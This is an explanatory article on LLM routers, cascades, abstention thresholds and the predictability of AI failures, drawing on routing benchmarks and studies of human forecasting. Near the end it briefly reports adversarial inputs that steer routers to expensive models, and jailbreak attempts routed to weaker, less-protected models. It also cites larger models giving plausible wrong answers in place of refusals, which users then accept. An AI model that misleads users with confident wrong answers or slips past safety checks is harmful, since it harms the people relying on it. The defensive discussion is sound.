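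This rule always runs some model. If the penalty for an error is 9, as before, answering is worth 0.2 with the large model and −1 with the small one, before subtracting the cost of the run. The user should then run the large model if a run costs less than 0.2 and abstain otherwise, because using the small model would be worse than abstaining even if it were free to run.

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, favours routers that predict each model's score and cost, because a user can then change the trade-off between them, λ, at any time. Routers that pick a model directly are usually trained for one trade-off. They can also learn from misleading labels. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a router trained to pick the cheapest model that succeeded in a single recorded run. If a small model succeeds 60% of the time on a type of question,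 it gets the label for 60% of those questions, and the router learns to choose it even for a user who needs much higher reliability.

The probabilities also have to be comparable across models. If both forecasts in the example are five points too high, the choice stays the same, because only the difference between them matters. But if λ is 0.05 and only the small model's forecast is too high, at 0.90, the router picks the small model and loses 12 percentage points of accuracy to save an amount worth 4.5 points. Assessors trained on different questions or with different graders can easily differ by this much, so it is safer to train and recalibrate all the assessors on the same questions.

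### Why the winning forecast is usually too high

When forecasts are noisy, a router that picks the model with the highest forecast tends to pick one whose forecast is too high by chance. If five models each have a 70% chance of success, and the forecasts vary around this with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest forecast will average about 82%. With ten models it will average about 85%, but in both cases the chosen model will succeed only 70% of the time.

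Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives an upper limit for the bias when each model's success rate is estimated from k runs on the question and there are M models:

bias ≤ √(ln M / 2k)

For 11 models and 30 runs each, the limit is 20 percentage points, which Chen considers too loose to use as a correction.

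The bias does no harm if the router only chooses a model, but it matters if the user then compares the winning forecast with a threshold to decide whether to abstain. Calibrating each assessor separately may not remove the bias, because low forecasts for the other models are also a sign that the question is hard. The remedy is to run the whole router on graded questions and fit a correction that maps its winning forecasts to the actual results.

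### Routing before an answer or after one

A cascade runs a cheap model first, checks its answer, and passes the question to a stronger model if the answer looks wrong. The user pays for both models on every question it passes on.

Suppose the large model from the example solves everything the small one does, plus 60% of the rest, which gives its 92% accuracy. Suppose also that a check that costs nothing to run flags 80% of the small model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones.

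| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 80% | 0.10 |
| Random mix of the two models | 84% | 0.42 |
| Cascade with the imperfect check | 90% | 0.42 |
| Cascade with a perfect check | 92% | 0.30 |
| Large model only | 92% | 1.00 |

A router that made equally good decisions before either model answered would match the imperfect cascade's 90% at a cost of 0.39, because it would not run the small model on the questions it sent to the large one. If the small model cost 0.5, the router would cost 0.66 and the cascade 0.82. Cascades are therefore best when the first model is very cheap and its answers are easy to check. They also make users wait for both models to answer the hardest questions.

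The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* describes several ways to check whether a model's answer is good enough to keep. In one cascade for programming, each model writes tests along with its code, and the question moves to a larger model if too few tests pass. AutoMix has the small model judge its own answer, and keeps that answer if the question seems too hard for the large model as well. Another method combines the two approaches by choosing the next model again after each answer. On one set of recorded results, it scored 87.2% on a measure that summarizes accuracy across different costs, compared with 84.5% for the best alternative.

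### From FrugalGPT to IRT-Router

FrugalGPT (2023) was an early cascade for language models. It tries models in an order learned in advance and stops when a trained scorer accepts the answer. Hybrid LLM (2024) instead chooses between a small and a large model before either answers. According to the survey, Hybrid LLM could send 20% of questions to Llama-2-13B instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a quality loss of at most 1%, but the loss was about 4% when it sent 40%.

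RouteLLM, also from 2024, learned from people's votes on which of two models' answers they preferred, supplemented by a language model's judgements. It recovered half of the quality gap between GPT-4 and the cheaper Mixtral by sending only 13% of questions to GPT-4, while random routing had to send 49%. The trained router also worked on new pairs of models, though *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* notes that it did worse the more the new pair's strengths differed from the original pair's.

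RouterBench (2024) published 405,000 recorded answers from 11 models so that researchers could test a router without running any model. IRT-Router (2025) applied item response theory to routing. It estimates each model's abilities from a description of the model and each question's difficulty from its embedding, then subtracts a penalty for cost. In the paper's test on RouterBench, IRT-Router was 80.7% accurate, against 80.0% for RouterBench's own predictive router, at less than half the cost.

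### Do complex routers beat simple ones?

Most new routers beat earlier ones in their developers' own tests, but these gains mostly disappear when all the routers use the same models and questions. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on 15 datasets with a pool of 20 small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the resulting averages.

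| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% |
| RouterDC | 61.3% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% |
| Avengers | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% |
| Oracle | 91.6% |

Avengers, the best router, groups similar questions into clusters without training a neural network. It closed 17% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle, less than the best selectors for combinatorial problems closed. Every router did worse than looking up the best model for each dataset. This suggests that the routers mainly learned to recognise the kind of question, in which case a short table of average scores by task might do as well.

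Li and colleagues also tested routers on 13 larger models, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate. The best routers raised average accuracy by up to 4% over GPT-5's or matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers, including FrugalGPT and Hybrid LLM, did not match its accuracy at any setting.

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average. One of them was the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the recorded questions most similar to a new one and picks the model that did best on them. It averaged 76.95%, compared with 77.01% for the top method. IRT-Router averaged 72.4% and Hybrid LLM 66.1%, though Hybrid LLM was designed to choose between only two models. Li had similarly found in 2025 that a well-tuned nearest-neighbour method often beat more complex routers.

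Lu and colleagues increased the training data from 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger embedding model and adjusted that model for routing. These changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.2 points, to 69.4%. The nearest-neighbour method reached the same accuracy with the extra data and the larger model, without the adjustment.

The top routers often chose different models, on up to 70% of the questions in one benchmark. But between two routers, each solved about as many questions that the other missed, so their average scores were nearly the same. One would expect this if the routers have learned the same broad patterns and their remaining differences are mostly noise.

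### How much of the gap to the oracle is luck?

The best routers in *The Routing Plateau* were 11 to 29 points below the oracle. As explained earlier, no router can close the part of this gap that comes from lucky answers. Two measurements suggest that this part is fairly small.

Chen used 30 answers per question from each of 11 open models. With one answer from each model, the chance that at least one was correct exceeded the success rate of the best model for each question by 0.4 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on a set of competition mathematics problems and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions. The models ran with little randomness, so the difference could be larger at other settings. Lu and colleagues used the majority of ten results instead of a single result, which lowered the oracle on their own benchmark from 82.7% to 81.7% and left about 93% of the gap.

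Most of the gap therefore seems to come from routers failing to predict which model will succeed, and it is concentrated in questions that few models can answer. On Lu and colleagues' benchmark, questions that at most three of the nine models solved made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap. Routers kept choosing the models that were strongest overall, even though correct answers to these questions were spread more evenly across the models.

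An oracle's score can also rise because it has more answers to pick from. *R2-Router* lets the oracle choose the length of each answer as well as the model, and reports a peak quality of 0.98, compared with 0.90 on an earlier benchmark with one answer per model. Some of that increase may come from the extra attempts.

### Routers in commercial use

Commercial services now route many users' questions. OpenAI built a router into GPT-5 that chooses among its models, and Microsoft's Azure, OpenRouter and Not Diamond offer routing to developers. Several of these services let the customer favour quality or cost, which has the same purpose as setting λ.

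*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 routers on 8,400 questions. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of difficulty but cost far more than the others, and Not Diamond ranked last overall because it often chose expensive models. Two academic routers cost about 35% less than their best model and lost less than 2% of its accuracy. Another cost almost four times as much as its best model without being more accurate. Each router used its own pool of models, so these results depend on the pool as well as the routing. This may be why a version of IRT-Router had the best combined score for accuracy and cost in *RouterArena* but did poorly in *The Routing Plateau*, where all the routers shared one pool.

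*RouterArena* also tested whether routers make the same choice after a question is paraphrased or misspelled. Many, including the commercial ones, did not. Switching models does little harm if both would succeed, but it makes the service less predictable for users.

A more recent test is less favourable to commercial routers. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) sent 800 questions to six routers and compared each with a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same average cost.

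| Router | Settings tested | Accuracy relative to the random mix (points) |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | −1.0 |
| Nadir | 2 | −1.4 to −1.8 |
| OpenRouter | 6 | −2.0 to −8.8 |
| Azure | 2 | −2.2 to −8.4 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | −4.1 to −8.8 |
| Orca | 1 | −10.5 |

Only the vLLM router trailed the random mix by a margin small enough to be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues had fitted that router to their own training data. The random mix had an advantage because the researchers, who work at Fastino Labs, chose its two models knowing how all 26 candidates had performed. But the routers also failed to beat a random mix of models from their own pools.

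The main reason is that Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so there was little to gain from routing between them. Wang and colleagues also built their own router for the same two models, using a predictor that reads another model's activations, and it did no better than the random mix either. Before adopting a router, it is worth checking whether one inexpensive model, or a fixed mix of two, is already good enough. In the probe-based routing experiment, a cheaper setting was nearly good enough on its own.

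Using more than two models did not help much in this test. Even with perfect knowledge of each question's difficulty, the best pair was always within one point of the best larger pool. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that different models lead in different subjects, but the difference may come from the models tested. Li and colleagues included several small models built for one subject, such as programming or finance, while Wang and colleagues mostly compared general-purpose models of very different strength.

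### Skipping the hardest questions

Routers that maximise p − λc tend to send questions of medium difficulty to the stronger model, because that is where it helps most. Wang and colleagues explain this with one-parameter item response theory. For a question of difficulty d, a model with ability θ₁ improves on one with ability θ₂ by

σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

If two models have abilities of 2 and 0, they succeed 73% and 27% of the time at a difficulty of 1, so using the stronger model improves accuracy by 46 percentage points. At a difficulty of 5, the improvement is only 4 points because both models nearly always fail. In their data, accuracy was 6.3 points higher when the stronger model was given the questions between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty than when it was given the hardest fifth.

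Wang and colleagues consider this a flaw in how researchers score routers, since users would want the stronger model to attempt a hard question, but they acknowledge that this is a judgement. If both models will probably fail, paying more for the stronger one gains little, and abstaining or asking a person is usually better. The stronger model is a reasonable choice when a partly correct answer has some value, although a label of 0 or 1 cannot record partial correctness.

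The same rule tends to send the stronger model questions with short answers, because those cost less to answer. Sending it the 20% of questions with the shortest answers cost 1.5% as much as sending it the hardest 20%, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower. This is efficient if every answer has the same value, but a poor policy if the long answers are reports or programs that matter more to the user. In that case, the value assigned to a correct answer should vary by question.

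### Always choosing the strongest model

Many routers choose the most expensive model for nearly every question once the budget allows it. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) found that several routers sent almost all RouterBench questions to GPT-4 at high budgets, although an oracle that picks the cheapest successful model used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of them.

They traced this to a general preference for strong models. On 95% of the questions, models with different prices did equally well, so a router could often choose a more expensive model without improving the answer. The researchers then split each router's scores into a model's average score and the part that depends on the question. When a cheaper and a more expensive model did equally well, three types of router favored the expensive one 93% to 99% of the time using only the averages, but about half the time using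 only the question-dependent part.

The comparison with the oracle exaggerates the waste, because nobody can know in advance that the cheap model will succeed. If the forecasts are 0.92 for the expensive model and 0.91 for the cheap one, and cost does not matter, choosing the expensive model is correct, even though both will usually get the question right. But most users care at least a little about cost. Lai and colleagues train their router to prefer the cheaper model when two are nearly equal. A small λ has much the same effect. With the costs in the earlier example, any λ above 0.011 would switch this choice to the cheaper model.

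### Manipulated inputs and unequal service

Attackers can craft inputs that make a router send them to an expensive model. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) reports that some of these inputs raised the average cost on one commercial router more than eightfold. The survey adds that a common filter for unnatural text failed to detect them. A spending limit for each user would cap the cost of a successful attack.

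Routing can also weaken safeguards. According to the survey, some routers that rely on a question's category sent attempts to bypass safety rules to weaker models with poorer protection. Safety checks should therefore apply to every model in the pool, because training a router on correctness and cost does not teach it to account for safety.

A provider's choice of λ may not suit its users. A company that charges a fixed subscription saves money whenever it uses a cheaper model, but the user is the one harmed if the answer is worse. The survey describes a theoretical analysis in which the best routing policy for the provider differs from the best one for users. In the most extreme case, the provider gains by making its service slower so that people use it less.

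Abstention and routing may also affect some groups of users more than others. The survey warns that if hard questions come more often from speakers of less common languages or people with unusual writing styles, routing to save money could give them worse answers. It reports no measurement of this effect in routers. Wang and colleagues' test could not have detected it, because all their questions were in English.

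A system may reject one group's questions more often than another's because the assessor underestimates the model's accuracy on that group, or because the model is less accurate on it. Suppose a model is right on 92% of questions from each of two groups, but its assessor predicts a 93% chance of success for the first group and 87% for the second, because the second group's wording is rare in the training records. At a threshold of 90%, the model would answer everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Recalibrating the assessor for each group would fix this. If the model really is right on only 87% of the second group's questions, the rejections protect those users from serious errors, and they need a better model or a person to help them. To tell these cases apart, a provider has to grade some of both the rejected and the accepted questions from each group.

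## Should predictability count as much as average accuracy?

Leaderboards usually rank AI systems by average accuracy. Zhou, Casares and colleagues argued in both the 2023 preprint and the 2026 journal version of *Predictable artificial intelligence* that predictability should take priority over performance. They call a system predictable if someone can tell beforehand which inputs it will succeed on.

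### The argument

Engineers can prove a program correct only if they have a specification of what it must do for every input, as they do for a sorting program. A general-purpose AI system has neither a specification nor a single task, so it can't be fully verified. This is the argument's first premise. People can still verify some individual answers, such as a mathematical proof, which a proof checker can confirm whichever model wrote it. In such cases, predicting success saves computing time but adds no safety.

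The second premise is that average accuracy is not a guide to single uses, as with the model that solves 98% of easy problems and 62% of hard ones. This matters more the more widely the chance of success varies between inputs. If the chance were 80% on every input, the average would be the best possible forecast for each one.

The third premise is that people can safely use a system that often fails, provided they know where it fails. For example, passengers can accept a self-driving car that refuses to drive in fog. Zhou, Casares and colleagues define a validity envelope as the largest set of conditions in which expected performance is at least ω and the average error of the forecasts is at most σ. The argument depends mostly on this premise, which holds only if users can recognise the limits in time and keep to them. The same researchers point out that a human driver who is supposed to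 take over in difficult conditions can make things worse if the driver cannot tell early enough that they are coming.

Predictability here means being able to predict only whether an AI's output will be good enough, not exactly what it will contain. Someone who already knew every word of a wedding invitation would not need an AI to write it.

These premises support the paper's weaker conclusion that, all else being equal, the more predictable of two systems is preferable. They don't show that predictability should come before performance, because they don't establish how much accuracy is worth giving up for it. In the competition for artificial agents described earlier, Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable. Zhou, Casares and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru could be preferable when accuracy is plotted against predictability, but the choice depends on how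 serious an error would be.

### When the less accurate system is better

Suppose system A answers 90% of questions correctly, and nothing about a question indicates whether A will fail on it. System B answers only 70% correctly, but a predictor identifies all its failures in advance. A correct answer is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0 and an error costs ℓ. The average value per question is

A: 0.9 − 0.1ℓ

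B: 0.7

B is better than A when the penalty for an error is more than twice the gain from a correct answer. When the penalty is more than nine times the gain, using A is worse than using no system.

No real predictor is as good as B's, so the last column of the table instead shows B with a calibrated predictor whose AUROC is 0.84, about what the best assessors reached on familiar tasks. The calculation assumes that the predictor's scores for successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width, and that B answers only when the expected value is positive.

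| Cost of an error | A | B, perfect predictor | B, realistic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0 (not used) | 0.70 | 0.07 |

With the realistic predictor, B does better than A only when the penalty for an error is above about 7. If A's failures were as predictable as B's, as measured by AUROC, A would be better at every penalty. A less accurate system is therefore worth choosing only if its failures are much easier to predict.

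The value of abstaining also matters. If it is worth a instead of 0, B with the perfect predictor is better when

ℓ > 2 − 3a

If a person takes over the rejected questions and each result is worth 0.5, B is better when the penalty for an error is more than 0.5. If every unanswered question carries a penalty of 1, B is better only when the penalty for an error is more than 5.

For low-stakes uses, such as suggesting product names, average accuracy is the better guide because a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds. For high-stakes uses, such as checking drug doses, predictability can easily matter more. But with a realistic predictor, the system may then answer few questions. At an error penalty of 20, B answers only about 15% of them. Neither quality should have a fixed weight, so a buyer who can estimate the penalties should compare the expected value of each system combined with its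 predictor.

### Can people foresee the failures?

The main studies of users' own judgement tested models that companies released in 2023 or earlier, so their results are best read as history.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text transformation. How hard people find a question helped to predict whether the models would get it wrong, but there was almost no range of easy questions on which the models made no errors. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail on "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

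The larger, instruction-trained models also declined fewer questions, and plausible wrong answers replaced many of the refusals. Participants who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. Model errors and participants' oversights were both rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. The study left out models that use tools or advanced reasoning methods, and most of its participants were not experts.

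People also have to generalise from the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) explains how this can make a more capable model do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly conclude that the first can do only arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then asks the first model only arithmetic questions and the second equal numbers of all three kinds, the first will get every question right and the second will get a third of them wrong.

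To measure such generalisation, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these responses. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A small language model trained on the responses predicted whether people would change their estimate, with an AUROC of 0.81.

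Vafa and colleagues combined this model of human beliefs with the results of eight language models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when errors and correct answers counted equally, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for the weakest model, Alpaca. When an error counted 99 times as much as a correct answer, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

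The evidence for this conclusion is weak. At the 99-to-1 setting, the score is almost exactly the average chance of failure that people assigned to questions the model got wrong. On average, then, people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a slightly above 60% chance of success on questions the models got wrong. The two models' scores differ by about one percentage point, based on 500 sampled pairs, and the score does not account for GPT-4 failing less often. This suggests people foresaw GPT-4's failures no better than those of a much weaker model.

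People's forecasts were also poor in an online game. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) asked players for the probability that GPT-4 would answer each of 28 questions correctly. Always saying 50% gives a logarithmic score of 0.69 per question, and lower is better. On Carlini's results page, the players' average score was worse than this on 26 questions and was 1.40 overall. A few wrong forecasts made with near certainty can raise an average like this a lot, so the typical player may have done better. The game was also meant to teach players about GPT-4's surprising strengths and weaknesses, so its questions were probably harder to predict than ordinary ones.

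People may make these mistakes partly because they expect an AI system to have a single level of ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In effect, people assumed the one-parameter version of item response theory.

### Can people learn to foresee them?

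Training may help people predict when a model will fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, taught them short descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then asked about the same questions again. Eighteen people became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

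The effect varied widely by topic. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on global facts but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. The researchers suggest that people applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. The study had no comparison group that repeated the questions without being taught. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, so the average gain may not carry over to other users.

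An earlier attempt to teach people the same patterns did not make their answers more accurate when they worked with the model. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may know the model is likely to be wrong but still use its answer because they cannot solve the problem themselves.

These studies don't establish how well people can predict current models, which reason before answering and often use tools. Current models probably fail on different inputs from the older ones, and researchers would have to repeat the surveys to find out whether people can predict those failures. The task may be hard for people and AI models alike, since even Claude Opus 5.5 was poor at judging how difficult most benchmark questions would be for AI systems.

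### Uncertainty that better knowledge can and cannot remove

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more information or a better method could reduce it, and aleatoric if it comes from randomness that no forecaster could remove. The expected Brier score given earlier is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the true chance of success and q is the forecast. The first term is aleatoric and the second is epistemic.

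This boundary depends partly on how people use the system. A model that always chooses the most probable next word is nearly deterministic. Majority voting can also make results more predictable. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of 25 attempts will be right about 98% of the time, but if it has a 30% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. An assessor that can tell these two kinds of question apart can then forecast the result with near certainty, although each answer takes 25 times as much computation.

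Some random failures do little harm because users notice them. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 language models as tools for automating medical assessment and ran each three times. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed to complete it on at least one run. A user can run such a model again, but a random wrong answer that looks right is much more dangerous.

### Who has to be able to predict it

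A system can be predictable to a machine-learning model with thousands of test records and still surprise everyone who uses it. Zhou, Casares and colleagues accept this and define unpredictability relative to a family F of possible predictors:

unpredictability = min over p̂ in F of the expected S(p̂, v)

Here p̂ is a predictor, v is the actual result, and S is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. For the self-driving system that fails on winding roads, single-feature predictors are enough. The value also depends on the mix of inputs, so a claim that a system is predictable means little unless it specifies both the predictor and the inputs.

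Developers can narrow the gap between machine and human predictors by showing users an assessor's forecast or by making failures easier for people to foresee. For the second approach, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues suggest training models so that their errors match human expectations of difficulty more closely. But human expectations can be less accurate than a trained predictor. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than human difficulty ratings did.

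The choice of predictor could also affect legal responsibility. Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue that liability should depend on whether any available diligent method could have predicted the harm, not on whether the developer predicted it. By that standard, better assessors would make more failures foreseeable, and a company that did not use one would find it harder to argue that a failure was an accident.

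### Will better models make only random mistakes?

As developers fix the failures that follow a pattern, the remaining ones may look random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models at least 30 times on most questions and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as always choosing the same wrong option, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, variance's share of the error fell with model size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy.

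A system can be predictable even if its errors vary between attempts. Suppose two models are both 90% accurate. One always succeeds on 80% of questions and has a 50% chance on the rest. The other has a 90% chance on every question. Both models fail randomly, in that another attempt at the same question might succeed. But a good assessor can eliminate the first model's errors by rejecting the uncertain 20% of questions, while no assessor can help with the second. Hägele and colleagues found that variance is higher on questions that need long reasoning, which suggests that at least some of it is concentrated in a recognisable kind of question.

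Some very accurate models fail in a clear pattern. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models answered nearly all the multiple-choice questions correctly. Their errors were concentrated in questions that required probability calculations or concerned knowledge that is still changing. On the hardest questions, different models often gave the same wrong answer, although a faulty answer key could produce the same result.

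Stringham and colleagues looked for kinds of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5, which covered 38% of its errors, and one for the stronger GPT-4o, which covered 11%. But a more accurate model will usually have fewer such groups above a fixed threshold, even if its errors are just as concentrated. A fairer test would look for groups where the error rate is several times the model's own average.

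### Rewarding systems for failing consistently

A measure of predictability can easily reward weak systems. Zhou, Casares and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always fails is fully predictable, and their own example shows that other weak models can score highly too. In the example, a classifier sends customer complaints to one of five departments, and its predictability is the chance that the best predictor correctly forecasts whether the classifier will choose the right one. They give a classifier that chooses at random a predictability of 20%, but it is wrong 80% of the time, so a predictor that always forecasts failure would be right 80% of the time. Another classifier always chooses the same department and is right 15% of the time. By the same reasoning, its predictability should be at least 85%, not the 70% they give.

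The reliability score for AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has a similar weakness. It is the average of three scores: consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, and predictability, which is one minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence. An agent would get a perfect reliability score if it solved the same one task in a hundred every time, failed the others in the same way every time, and always stated its chances correctly. Rabanser and colleagues intend reliability to be separate from capability, so their score is useful only next to accuracy.

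Joint scores such as the predictably valid region avoid this problem, and so does the validity envelope, which requires good performance as well as good forecasts. Expected value also avoids it, because in the comparison of A and B, a system that always fails has a value of 0 even with a perfect predictor, since the user never runs it.

### Trusting the predictor too much

A forecast can make users careless. Suppose a model is 90% accurate, and a user who checks every answer catches half of the errors, so 5% of the answers are wrong and go unnoticed. An assessor then selects questions on which the model is 94% accurate. If the user stops checking because the forecasts look reassuring, 6% of the accepted answers will be wrong, which leaves the user worse off even though the model is more accurate on the selected questions.

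People react strongly to unreliable advice. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which unreliable AI advice made people much less accurate but twice as confident. It also cites experiments from 2015 in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than a human forecaster. A user could likewise give up on a good assessor after seeing a model fail on inputs the assessor gave a 90% chance of success, even though the model should fail on one in ten of them.

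Developers should therefore test whether the forecasts improve people's decisions as well as how accurate the forecasts are. For high-stakes uses, it may be safer for software to block the rejected questions than to show a percentage and leave the decision to the user.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Regulators in older industries require companies to anticipate failures. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail, and the Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By contrast, standard benchmarks for AI agents do not report whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail.

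Formal documents on AI mention predictability in more general terms. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology cited by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, describes it as a property that lets people make reliable assumptions about the outcome, but sets no performance requirement. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to state its expected accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A provider might write, for instance, that accuracy drops on handwritten forms. This is more useful than an average alone, but neither document requires a probability of success for each input.
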